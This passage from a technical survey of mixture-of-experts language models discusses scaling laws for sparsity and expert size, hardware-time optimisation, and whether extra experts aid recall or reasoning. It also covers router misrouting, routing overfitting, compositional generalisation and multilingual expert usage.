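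The Amazon researchers then fixed only the compute and used the formula to choose the numbers of active parameters and tokens. At each of five budgets from $3 \times 10^{19}$ to $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, the predicted loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the edge of the tested range. They found no best intermediate sparsity when counting only arithmetic.

### The size of the experts

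At the same total size, sparsity and number of tokens, a layer can have a few large experts or many small ones. Amazon's formula predicts that smaller experts are always better. For the 20-billion-parameter model above, it predicts that raising $G$ from 1 to 4 lowers the loss by 0.05, and that raising it to 8 lowers the loss by another 0.01. In the actual runs, the loss fell up to $G = 4$ and then levelled off or rose slightly, so the formula overstates the benefit of very small experts.

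Designers also have to divide compute between the experts and attention. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best ratio of expert compute to attention compute rises with the compute budget, but more slowly in sparser models. According to its formula, ten times the compute raises the best ratio by about 41% when 90% of the experts are inactive, and by about 28% when 98% are. Using the same ratio to compare models of different sizes could therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

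### Counting hardware time

Developers pay for processor time, and only part of it goes to useful arithmetic. When a layer has many experts, each one receives few tokens at a time, and small batches use a processor poorly. Sending tokens between processors takes time as well. If $C_{\text{peak}}$ is the number of operations a cluster could perform at full speed in the time available, and $u$ is the fraction that becomes arithmetic the model needs, then the model can train on

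$$D = \frac{u\,C_{\text{peak}}}{6 N_a}$$

tokens. A sparser design may have a lower $u$ and so train on less text.

To estimate $u$, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* combines measured speeds of individual operations with a model of how the processors share the work. Its predictions were within 15% of the measured values on average for three model sizes. In a simulation with 512 processors, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse one.

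This changes which design is best. With 32 processors and five days, the sparsest design considered (98.5%) could not finish the training planned from arithmetic alone. The best design that made full use of the five days had an intermediate sparsity, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower.

A larger search covered 256 processors running for 20 days, with a $C_{\text{peak}}$ of $9.95 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The best design ran 2 of 96 experts per layer and had 14.5 billion active parameters out of roughly 330 billion. Its $u$ was only 12.4%, which gives

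$$D = \frac{0.124 \times 9.95 \times 10^{23}}{6 \times 14.5 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.42 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

Another design completed 58% more useful arithmetic in the same 20 days but had a higher predicted loss. It was less sparse and had larger experts, so it used the processors well, but each operation reduced the loss by less.

The researchers repeated the search with periods of 10 to 40 days and clusters of 128 to 1,024 processors. The best sparsity stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3%, with no clear trend as compute increased. The three large models compared earlier, Kimi K3, A.X K2 and Motif 3, have sparsities in this range, though their developers used different hardware and software.

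These optima are predictions well beyond the data, since the 20-day design would use about 150 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. To test the method, the researchers trained four models with 66 to 250 billion total parameters, each on more than 200 billion tokens. The performance model correctly ranked the four models by hardware efficiency.

Two of these runs compare differently depending on whether compute is measured in arithmetic or hardware time. One model had 126 billion total parameters and 5.6 billion active ones, and the other had 250 billion and 8.5 billion. For much of training, the smaller model reached a given loss with less arithmetic. But the larger model used the hardware about 1.2 times as efficiently, and it overtook the smaller one much earlier when compared on hardware time. This supports measuring hardware time, but it doesn't confirm that an intermediate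 sparsity is best, because the larger model was slightly sparser (96.6% against 95.6%) and also had wider experts, which probably explain some of its efficiency.

### A law with an optimum near seven active experts

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, reached conclusions that seem to contradict these results. They ran 446 experiments at Tencent and concluded that the best number of active experts is about seven and that models can be too sparse. Their law has five inputs: total parameters, active parameters, tokens, the number $q$ of active experts (including shared ones), and the fraction $s$ of the active experts that are shared. With rounded coefficients,

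$$A = 0.158\,q + \frac{7.24}{q} + 5.14\,s^2 - 3.24\,s$$

$$L = A\left(\frac{1}{N^{0.238}} + \frac{0.0013}{N_a^{0.238}} + \frac{0.045\,N_a}{N}\right) + \frac{38.1}{N^{0.238}} + \frac{27129}{D^{0.469}} + \frac{31.1}{N_a^{0.238}} + 1.82$$

Only $A$ depends on $q$, and it is smallest at $q = \sqrt{7.24/0.158}$, or about 6.8. This result holds when total parameters, active parameters and tokens are all fixed. Increasing $q$ then divides the same active parameters into smaller experts and raises the total number of experts. So the optimum concerns the size of the experts and does not limit how many a layer should store. The loss also changes little near the optimum. For a model with 3 billion total parameters, 5% of them active, the formula gives a loss only 0.01 higher with 20 active experts than with seven, and 0.04 higher with one.

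The conclusion about sparsity depends on a different comparison. Zhao and colleagues fixed the total parameters and the tokens and asked how many parameters should be active. Their formula gives an optimum of about 43% for a model with 21 billion parameters and 20% for one with 1 trillion. But activating more parameters on the same text takes more compute. The formula's predictions for a model with 3 billion total parameters, seven active experts and $s = 0.31$ show how much this matters:

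| Active share | Training tokens | Relative compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 billion | 1 | 2.68 |
| 20% | 40 billion | 4 | 2.59 |
| 20% | 10 billion | 1 | 2.85 |

When both models train on the same text, the one with 20% active is better, but it uses four times the compute. With equal compute, the sparser model has a much lower predicted loss because it trains on four times as many tokens. All three settings are within the study's ranges of size and data.

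The optimum also depends on how the researchers varied the active share. They kept the number of active experts constant, made each expert larger, and reduced the number of routed experts to keep their total size the same. At a high active share, the layer therefore had only a few large experts. The rise in loss beyond the optimum reflects this smaller choice of experts, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that activating more experts of the same size would generally lower the loss.

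They also calculated a target that requires less compute by adding active parameters in steps of 1% of the total until a step lowered the loss by less than a chosen threshold. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, a threshold of 0.001 gives 11% active parameters, and a threshold of 0.005 gives 5%. These figures depend on a judgement about how much improvement justifies the extra compute, and on the assumption that the amount of text is fixed.

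### Do the laws conflict?

The table applies the three laws from 2025 and 2026 to a model that keeps 1 billion active parameters and 20 billion training tokens while its total parameters grow from 2 to 20 billion. All three predict a lower loss. The first figure is approximate because that law is based on the number of inactive experts, while the example is stated in inactive parameters.

| | *Parameters vs FLOPs* | Zhao and colleagues | *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* |
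|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted change in loss | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Best sparsity with only compute fixed | The highest tested | Not the main comparison | The highest tested |
| Other optimum reported | Intermediate for small models of fixed total size | 20–43% of parameters active, with total size and tokens fixed | 91.5–96.3% sparse, with hardware time fixed |
| Largest runs used in the fit | $10^{21}$ operations | 3.4 billion total parameters, 50 billion tokens | 79 billion total parameters, 56 billion tokens |

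The laws agree on whether adding experts lowers the loss when compute is fixed, and most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies held different things fixed. Some disagreement remains about expert size, for which the Tencent law has an optimum and the Amazon formula doesn't. However, Amazon's own runs levelled off at the smallest expert size, which is closer to the Tencent result than to Amazon's formula.

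### Do more experts change the exponent or only the constant?

In a law of the form $a/N_a^\alpha$, a smaller constant $a$ lowers the term by the same percentage at every size, while a larger exponent $\alpha$ gives an advantage that grows with size. In the 2022 law, the exponent depends on the number of experts, since the coefficient on $\log B$ is $a + c \log E$, where $a$ is a different constant. With a positive $c$, the loss fell more slowly as the base model grew when there were more experts.

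Amazon's capacity term doesn't allow this. Because $N = N_a/(1-S)$, it can be rewritten as

$$\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{a(1-S)^{\alpha}}{N_a^{\alpha}}$$

At a sparsity of 95%, the constant is 27% smaller than for a dense model with the same active parameters, and the exponent is the same. But the exponent is the same because of the choice of formula, so a good fit is only weak evidence that sparsity leaves it unchanged.

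Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, approached the question mathematically. The result is an upper bound on the average squared error of a network that learns a smooth function from $n$ examples. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the bound is

$$N_a^{-2r/m} + \frac{N_a}{n} + \frac{T \ell k \log(eE/k)}{n}$$

where $r$ measures how smooth the function is, $m$ is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, $T$ is the number of blocks, and $\ell$ is the length of the input. The first term is the error that remains because a network with $N_a$ active parameters can't represent the function exactly. The second reflects the difficulty of estimating those parameters from limited data, and the third the number of ways in which the router could assign tokens to experts.

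The exponents match those for dense networks, with active parameters in place of total parameters. The number of experts appears only in the third term, and increasing it makes the bound worse. With four active experts, going from 16 to 64 experts increases that term by 58%.

A separate theorem in the same paper bounds the representation error by a constant times the smaller of $N_a^{-2r/m}$ and $E^{-2r/m}$. In principle, adding experts could therefore reduce the error. As written, though, $E^{-2r/m}$ is the smaller term only if a layer has more experts than the network has active parameters, and no model discussed here does.

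The paper's small experiments only partly matched this worst case. When there were at most eight experts for each active one, the loss was higher with more routing choices, as the bound suggests. Above that ratio, more experts helped. With four active, going from 16 to 64 experts lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes the improvement to specialisation, which the bound doesn't take into account. Because the bound has to hold for every possible routing pattern, it can't show that extra experts are useless in a trained model. But one comparison between 16 and 64 experts can't separate a change in the exponent from a change in the constant, so the question remains open for large language models.

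### How far can the fits be trusted?

Current models are much larger than the models used in these fits, though their sparsity is within the fitted range. Kimi K3 has about 35 times as many total parameters as the largest model in the Amazon fit, and about 38 times as many active ones. Zhao and colleagues checked their law on models with up to 9 billion total parameters and 100 billion training tokens, also far below current practice. Each law also depends on the training text, router and optimiser settings used to fit it. Amazon's models had at most 70 training tokens per active parameter, so the fit doesn't cover small models that developers train for much longer.

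The loss in these laws is also an average over all tokens, so the same formula would fit even if the loss fell mainly because of better recall of facts rather than better reasoning.

A lower average loss doesn't show that the model needs every expert. The formulas include the number of stored parameters but no measure of usage. The Amazon researchers did track usage in their four largest models, counting an expert as starved if it received less than 5% of an equal share of a batch. The number of starved experts fell to nearly zero early in training. The extra experts were therefore used, but this doesn't show that each one contributed to the lower loss.

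The same law suggests that the last few experts can contribute little on average. If the 20-billion-parameter model in the worked example had 18 billion total parameters, with the same active parameters and training text, its predicted loss would be only 0.004 higher. That figure is for a smaller model trained from the start, whose experts would have learned to predict the text without the missing ones. Removing experts after training could raise the loss by more or less than this, depending on which experts are removed and what text the model then has to predict.

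## Does the extra capacity help with reasoning and unfamiliar data, or mainly with recall?

Scaling laws predict only the average loss, so they can't show whether extra experts mainly improve recall or reasoning. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argued that extra experts mostly improve recall. Later experiments support this claim for models trained on a limited amount of text, and show that adding experts can even make mathematical reasoning worse. It remains unclear how far this applies to models trained on much more text.

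### The theoretical argument

The reasoning problem in the paper concerns graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by edges. Given the list of edges, a model must decide whether a path of exactly two edges leads from a fixed start to a fixed end, which means checking whether some point is joined to both. Other graph problems, such as finding a shortest path, are at least as hard.

In a transformer with one layer, attention gathers information from the whole input into one vector, and the feed-forward layer or expert computes the answer from that vector alone. Let $V$ be the number of points in the graph, $N$ the length of the input, and $m$ the model's width, which is the length of the vector. To compare the neighbours of the start with those of the end, the model has to pass roughly $V$ bits of information through the vector. Each of its $m$ numbers holds about $\log N$ bits.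 For a fixed number of attention heads, the width must therefore satisfy

$$m \geq c\,\frac{V}{\log N}$$

for some constant $c$. The experts come after this bottleneck. They can't recover information that the vector lacks, so the bound is the same for one expert and for a thousand. A dense model of width $V$ can solve the problem.

Jelassi and colleagues then compared models with equal total parameters. A dense layer of width $m_d$ has on the order of $m_d^2$ parameters, and a mixture of $E$ experts of width $m_s$ has on the order of $E m_s^2$, so equal totals require $m_s = m_d/\sqrt{E}$. With 64 experts, a mixture that matches a dense layer of width 1,024 has a width of only 128. Once $E$ exceeds a multiple of $(\log N)^2$, the mixture is too narrow for a problem that the dense model can solve. A dense model of width 128 would fail too, so the failure comes from the narrow width rather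 than from routing. The proof covers only one layer, and deeper models can work through a problem in stages.

Memorisation has no such bottleneck. Suppose a model has to learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for $n$ random inputs. The router can divide the inputs into $E$ groups of about $n/E$, and each expert memorises one group. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the mixture needs

$$N_a \approx \frac{n}{E} + Em, \qquad N_{\text{total}} \approx n + Em$$

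where $Em$ is the size of the router. A dense model needs about $n$ parameters, all of them active, because there are $2^n$ possible sets of labels and a smaller model can't represent them all. With a million inputs, a width of 100 and 100 experts, the mixture uses about 20,000 active parameters and the dense model about a million.

### Phone books, shortest paths and pretrained models

Jelassi and colleagues tested both halves of the argument on small models that ran two experts per token. In the memory test, models learned phone books of 100,000 to 3 million made-up names and numbers. The largest phone book that a model could recall with 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, even when few were active. A mixture with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many active parameters. In the reasoning test, models learned to find shortest paths in graphs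 of 50 points. Extra experts improved accuracy only a little, and accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters.

The researchers also pretrained dense models and mixtures on about 65 billion tokens, with one set of models trained on general text and another on mathematics. The mixtures roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on five benchmarks of world knowledge, but did worse than them on nine commonsense benchmarks and five mathematical ones.

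That comparison puts mixtures at a disadvantage, because a mixture does much less arithmetic per token than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. When the models compared had the same prediction error on held-out text, the mixtures were better at recalling facts than the dense models and about as good at reasoning. So the experiments show that experts add less to reasoning than to knowledge, but not that they damage reasoning.

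One result suggests that the extra capacity does some harm. The researchers compared accuracy on mathematical problems from the training data and on similar new problems. Above 159 million parameters, the gap was larger for mixtures than for dense models, although both had seen the training problems only once. The mixtures may have memorised more of the solutions.

### When adding experts made mathematics worse

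Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) varied the number of experts over a wider range in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained 16-layer models on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. The models had widths of 512 to 2,048 and 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 ran for each token.

The researchers tested the models on four main benchmarks. TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. GSM8K contains school math word problems, and GSM-Plus contains altered versions of them. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured task loss, the loss on the tokens of the correct answer.

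Adding experts steadily lowered the pretraining loss, and the task loss on TriviaQA and HellaSwag fell with it. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and GSM-Plus, the task loss fell at first and then rose. Accuracy on GSM8K also stopped improving and sometimes declined. Sparser models did better at mathematics when few parameters were active, but denser models did better when many were.

Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag as a test of memorisation, while Jelassi and colleagues count it as commonsense reasoning. The contrast between knowledge questions and mathematics is therefore better supported than the general contrast between recall and reasoning.

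The mathematical result held when the researchers removed the GSM8K training problems, and synthetic problems based on them, from the pretraining data. The same pattern appeared on two programming benchmarks when they trained models mostly on Python code.

Further training on mathematics did not remove the decline. This training used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a problem and makes the better ones more likely. It raised accuracy in general, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer. Sampling 128 answers to each problem and choosing the most common one gave the same result, but as the number of samples grew, the decline became smaller in models with eight active experts and larger in models with two. The pattern after reinforcement learning also changed somewhat in the models trained without GSM8K-related data, and the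 paper does not explain why.

### Data per parameter

Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, adding experts also reduced the amount of text per parameter. The table shows this effect for models of width 1,024 with two active experts, counting only the parameters in the experts and assuming that all experts are used equally.

| Experts per layer | Parameters in all experts | Training tokens per parameter | Tokens processed by each expert |
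|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 billion | 155 | 31 billion |
| 64 | 6.4 billion | 19 | 3.9 billion |
| 256 | 25.8 billion | 4.9 | 1 billion |

Nakamura and colleagues found that mathematical accuracy peaked near 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Accuracy was lower in larger models, which had too little training text per parameter, and in smaller models, which had too few parameters. Knowledge kept improving as tokens per parameter fell, since a rarely used expert can still store facts.

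The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter describes the best model size for a fixed amount of text, but a given model can keep improving beyond that ratio. The researchers trained one model, with 16 experts and two active, on both 125 billion and 1 trillion tokens. With the larger amount, its ratio rose from about 19 to 155, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 31.8% to 36.3%.

TriviaQA accuracy improved much more in the longer run, from 27.9% to 53.5%. But most of the added text came from general web pages. By the paper's list of sources, mathematics made up only about 7% of the longer run, compared with 26% of the shorter one, so eight times as much text contained only about twice as much mathematics. The researchers ran this test at just one level of sparsity, so it can't show whether the best number of experts rises with more text. They acknowledge that it might, even for reasoning.

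### Active compute

Data per parameter doesn't explain all of the difference. Models with more active experts did better at mathematics when compared at the same ratio of tokens to total parameters, and also when compared at the same pretraining loss. With the number of active parameters held constant, changing the number of active experts made almost no difference. The amount of computation per token therefore seems to matter more than the number of experts it is split among.

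Running more experts per token increases both the arithmetic done on each token and the training each expert receives. If a layer with 64 experts runs eight per token instead of two, its total parameters stay the same, but the arithmetic in the experts quadruples and each expert processes about 15.6 billion training tokens instead of 3.9 billion. Better reasoning could come from the extra arithmetic or from better-trained experts.

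One test increased only the arithmetic, by taking a model trained with two of its 128 experts active and running more of them after training. Running four sometimes improved the accuracy of single answers, but two worked best when the final answer was chosen by a vote over many answers. This suggests that extra active experts help mainly if the model trains with them. The router had never learned to combine four experts, though, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit from the arithmetic itself.

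Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2*, faced this choice when they designed a coding model at the software company JetBrains. They fixed the number of experts at 64 because more would not fit in the memory of one processor. Latency was about 1.5 times lower with two experts per token than with eight, but models with more active experts scored better on the team's benchmarks. They chose eight, for a model with 12 billion total parameters and 2.5 billion active ones.

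The comparison kept the number of experts the same, so it supports the importance of active compute but doesn't show that extra experts harm reasoning. The report also doesn't give the comparison's scores or training length. The final model trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 900 for each of its total parameters, so a shortage of text is unlikely to be a problem, and memory limited the number of experts anyway.

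### What do the sparse models of 2026 refute?

Recent models with few active parameters reason well. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares DeepSeek's new base model with the earlier V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters. Both are mixtures of experts. The report lists 8 and 16 billion active parameters for the new model. The new model's world knowledge is comparable to V4-Pro's, and it comes close to or beats V4-Pro on several reasoning and coding benchmarks.

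This refutes any claim that strong reasoning requires a fixed, large number of active parameters, but it doesn't show whether a less sparse model would have reasoned better with the same data and compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes part of the improvement to better training data, and better data can outweigh a loss from having fewer active parameters. To test the finding of Nakamura and colleagues at this scale, a developer would have to train models with different numbers of experts on the same large dataset and compare them on both knowledge and mathematics.

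The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also a poor guide to current models. It comes from much smaller models trained on one amount of text, with a mixture unusually rich in mathematics, and a different dataset could move the optimum in either direction. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion total parameters, would need 56 trillion training tokens to match the ratio.

Recent models provide more evidence that extra capacity helps with knowledge. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) tested the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on a benchmark of specialised knowledge and found that mixtures scored higher than dense models with the same number of active parameters. Gains from size were modest among the largest mixtures, where a model with 397 billion total parameters scored 43.0% and one with 122 billion scored 38.9%. The larger model also had more active parameters (17 billion against 10 billion), so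 idle experts may not account for all of the difference.

### Does the router choose the wrong experts?

A model can fail at a reasoning step because none of its experts can help, or because the router doesn't select the ones that could. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tried to separate these explanations in four open models. They took solutions that the models had written and that reached the correct answer. For each token, they compared the router's choice of experts with 32 alternative sets of the same size, drawn at random from the highest-scoring experts. They recorded the probability that the model gave to the solution's next token with each set.

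The table gives the results on difficult competition problems for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts. The researchers grouped tokens by their average probability under the alternative choices.

| | Above 90% | 50 to 90% | Up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best choice found | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
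| How often the router's choice was best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

On most tokens, the choice of experts hardly mattered. On uncertain tokens, which Yoon and colleagues call fragile, a different set of experts would have raised the probability of the correct continuation by about 20 percentage points in one model and by 12 to 25 points in the other three.

They attribute the gap to routers getting no training signal from skipped experts, as described earlier. Load balancing makes the router try more experts overall but doesn't identify the best ones for a particular token.

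The 20-point gap overstates what a better router could achieve. The researchers picked the best of 33 choices after seeing the correct token, which a router can't do. Even if all the choices were equally good on average, their probabilities would vary, and the highest would exceed a typical one. The router's choice was best less often than the 3% expected by chance, but this doesn't show that it was worse than average. The alternatives are random variations on the router's own ranking, so its choice may tend to fall in the middle of their range. It was among the best ten on 36.7% of fragile tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance.

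In a more direct test, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which contains less than 0.001% of the model's parameters.

1. Find tokens in correct solutions on which the current loss is above 0.1.
2. Sample alternative sets of experts and measure the loss with each.
3. If the best alternative has a lower loss than the current choice, raise the scores of the experts found only in the alternative and lower the scores of those found only in the current choice.
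4. Give more weight to tokens on which the difference in loss is larger.

They trained on about 2,000 correct solutions and tested two models on problems from AIME and HMMT, two high-school mathematics competitions. For each problem, they generated 160 answers and used them to estimate the chance that at least one of $K$ answers would be correct. This chance was slightly higher with the new router for most values of $K$, and for some values the difference was larger than the statistical uncertainty.

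So the experts already contained some ability that the original router did not use. But the improvement was small, and it's unclear how the new router produced it. On the original solutions, the new router's choice was the best one for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, yet the average probability of the correct token in that group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The training also exposed the router to more correct mathematical solutions. The paper compares the new router only with the original, not with a similarly small update elsewhere in the model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on routing.

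Poor routing also isn't specific to mathematics. The gap on fragile tokens was 21 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 19 on AIME. Routing errors may therefore contribute to weak reasoning without explaining why extra experts help more with knowledge than with reasoning. A better router also would not widen the vector that limits the models in the proof by Jelassi and colleagues.

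### Collapse and overfitting

A routed network can also do badly on new data because the router fits the training examples too closely. In *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019) argued that this problem is the opposite extreme from collapse, where the router sends every input to the same unit. A collapsed network underfits because it can't treat different kinds of input differently. If the router sends almost every input along its own path, each path fits only a few examples, including their noise.

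Their illustration uses data scattered around a straight line. The network has three units, which multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8. The router can apply up to three units in a row, including repeats, so these three parameters give 19 different slopes. For example, applying the first unit and then the third multiplies the input by 2.4. A router that picks a slope for each small region of the data can follow random bumps that a single line would smooth out. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so deep networks have even more freedom to do this.

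Rosenbaum and colleagues observed both overfitting and collapse. In one experiment, a network was trained to classify whether one sentence followed from another. The routed and ordinary versions both classified more than 99.5% of the training examples correctly, but the routed version was about 10% less accurate on new ones. In an image experiment, most of the routers collapsed, which wasted the extra units, but the networks were still as accurate as an ordinary network. Routing by task label instead of by the details of each input reduced overfitting, because the router could no longer respond to accidental features.

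Routing doesn't always cause extra overfitting. Rokah and colleagues compared dense and routed image classifiers of about the same total size on CIFAR-10. All reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On validation images, the dense version reached 87.9% and the version that ran two of eight experts reached 88.2%. The researchers routed only the final part of the network, so the router had far fewer possible paths than in a deep routed network. The validation images were also similar to the training images, so the comparison tests only ordinary generalisation.

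### New combinations of known skills

If each expert learned a separate skill, a router could in principle handle an unfamiliar task by combining familiar experts in a new way. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* with SRAVEN, a set of artificial puzzles in which a model has to infer the rules behind a grid of symbols. There were eight possible rules, and the researchers held out a quarter of the rule combinations from training for testing.

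The transformers had eight experts in each layer. Models that ran only one expert per token had the lowest accuracy on new combinations at every level of difficulty. Running two worked well on easy puzzles but not on hard ones. For puzzles with four or more rules, the best number of active experts rose roughly with the number of rules.

The improvement may have come from each expert specialising in certain rules, as the researchers suggest, but they didn't identify which rule each expert handled. Models with more active experts also did more arithmetic and trained each expert on more tokens, as in the experiments of Nakamura and colleagues. Either difference could explain the improvement without a separate expert for each rule.

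They also changed the number of active experts in Mixtral, a trained language model that normally runs two of its eight experts, and asked it to write short texts combining several language skills. With four skills, the default setting scored zero on all three measures, and running four or five experts gave the best scores. These results are weak evidence because running a single expert also beat the default on one measure, and the published scores for three and eight experts are identical in every entry, which suggests an error in the table.

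Robots offer a more concrete test, because a skill such as grasping a mug is visible in their movements. *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (2026) trained models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The models had no skill labels, yet some experts came to handle the same movement in different tasks, while many others remained specific to one task or had no clear role. The routed model performed about as well as the version without experts, and the paper leaves generalisation to longer combinations of skills for future work.

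*Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested whether experts trained on one set of tasks could be reused for others. The researchers trained a model on 90 simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each, then froze all its experts. For ten longer tasks, they retrained only the router and a component that predicts which skill comes next, using one, five or ten demonstrations per task. They also tested new pairings of actions and objects. The model learned the new tasks with its experts frozen, so the experts held movements useful beyond the original tasks. It still needed demonstrations to learn when to use them.

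## How does usage shift when the data or the task changes?

Retraining the router, as in the robot experiment, is one way to change which experts a network uses. An expert's usage share depends on the input tokens, the vectors that earlier layers compute from them, and the router's parameters, including any balancing biases. In a frozen network, the shares can change only if the input does. Further training can also change the shares by changing the vectors and the router.

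### The same passages in different languages

Translations are useful for studying frozen networks because the subject stays the same while the language changes. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared English passages with their translations into 12 other languages. They used OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens and measured how far this average diverged from the English version's. They corrected for routing becoming more concentrated in later layers.

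The choice of experts for other languages differed greatly from the choice for English in the first and last layers, but little in between. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, which has little ability outside English, only the languages it handles better, such as French and Chinese, showed the pattern. Phi-3.5-MoE used the same few experts in its first layer for every language, which the researchers could not explain. Studies of dense models had already suggested that the middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and routers that receive similar vectors would choose similar experts.

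Kim and colleagues' 155-billion-parameter model fits only half of this pattern, because its routing for non-English languages stayed close to the overall average until the final layers. Their prompts were not translations of one another, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The models scored higher on Belebele, a reading test based on the same passages, in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. In OLMoE, the correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy was between −0.95 and −0.80 in every middle layer. It was weaker in GPT-OSS, at −0.40 to −0.60. In Bambara, the models performed close to chance and their routing stayed far from that of English throughout. Bandarkar and colleagues found that relatedness to English, which could affect both scores and routing, explained only a small part of the pattern.

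To test for a causal effect, they found experts that ran much more often on English mathematical or medical text than on general English text. They then made the routers favour these experts in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2% across three models and two tasks. Doing the same in other layers, or favouring experts associated with non-English languages, made results worse. So some experts that would have helped were underused. But because the intervention favoured experts for the task, it doesn't show that routing more like English helps in general.

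Differences between subjects had the opposite pattern. Mathematical and medical text diverged most from general text in the middle layers, although these differences were smaller than those between languages.

### Experts used mainly by one language

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, first identified the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that each language used most often. They then called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than a set fraction of the expert's usage, after adjusting for the amount of text in each language. Languages from the same family or with similar scripts, such as Russian and Ukrainian, tended to share experts. Exclusive experts were most common in the early and late layers.

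English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, had the most exclusive experts. Other well-resourced languages, such as German and French, had very few and still performed well. Swahili and Bengali had more than German and French but performed worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model uses the shared experts less for Swahili and Bengali, so these languages benefit less from what it learned in English and Chinese.

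They then blocked each language's exclusive experts and tested the model on school mathematics problems in that language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Layers with blocked experts | Bengali | Swahili | Chinese | English | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 54.8 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 84.5 |
| Early | 53.6 | 6.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 73.1 |
| Middle | 84.0 | 48.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 83.6 |
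| Late | 72.4 | 20.4 | 87.6 | 94.4 | 78.4 |

Blocking another language's early experts lowered performance by only 1.2 points on average, so the damage was mostly specific to the language whose experts were blocked. The small effect in the middle layers is weaker evidence that those layers are language-neutral, because they had fewer exclusive experts to block. English performance fell by less than a point in any group of layers despite its many exclusive experts, so an expert can be used mainly for one language without being necessary for it.

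### Nine subjects and the "Standing Committee"

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that the same few experts, which they called a Standing Committee, kept most of their routing weight across subjects. If experts divided the work by subject, a change from law to chemistry should bring in different experts.

The study used three frozen models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It grouped the subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, humanities, and business and law, and identified the committee for each layer.

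1. Record the router's probability for every expert at the last token of each question, and average these probabilities within each domain.
2. Rank the experts in each domain. Any expert outside the top $k$ gets rank $k+1$, where $k$ is the number of experts that the model runs per token.
3. Keep the experts that are in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, which here means at least eight of the nine.
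4. Compute the mean and variance of each remaining expert's rank. Remove an expert if another one is at least as good on both and better on one.

For example, suppose three experts have mean ranks of 1.5, 3 and 4, with variances of 2, 0.5 and 1. The third is worse than the second on both measures, so only the first two form the committee.

In all three models, the top-$k$ expert sets of two domains had an average overlap of about 0.87, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of eight that share seven experts overlap by 0.78, so most pairs of domains in OLMoE and Qwen3 shared at least seven of their eight experts.

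The next table shows some of the larger committees. The last column gives the share a committee of that size would have if the layer split all its weight equally among the same $k$ experts in every domain.

| Model and layer | Committee size | Share of routing weight | Share with $k$ equal experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 2 of 64 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 3 of 64 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
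| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 11 | 3 of 64 | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 of 64 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3, layer 33 | 5 of 128 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3, layer 46 | 3 of 128 | 50.9% | 37.5% |

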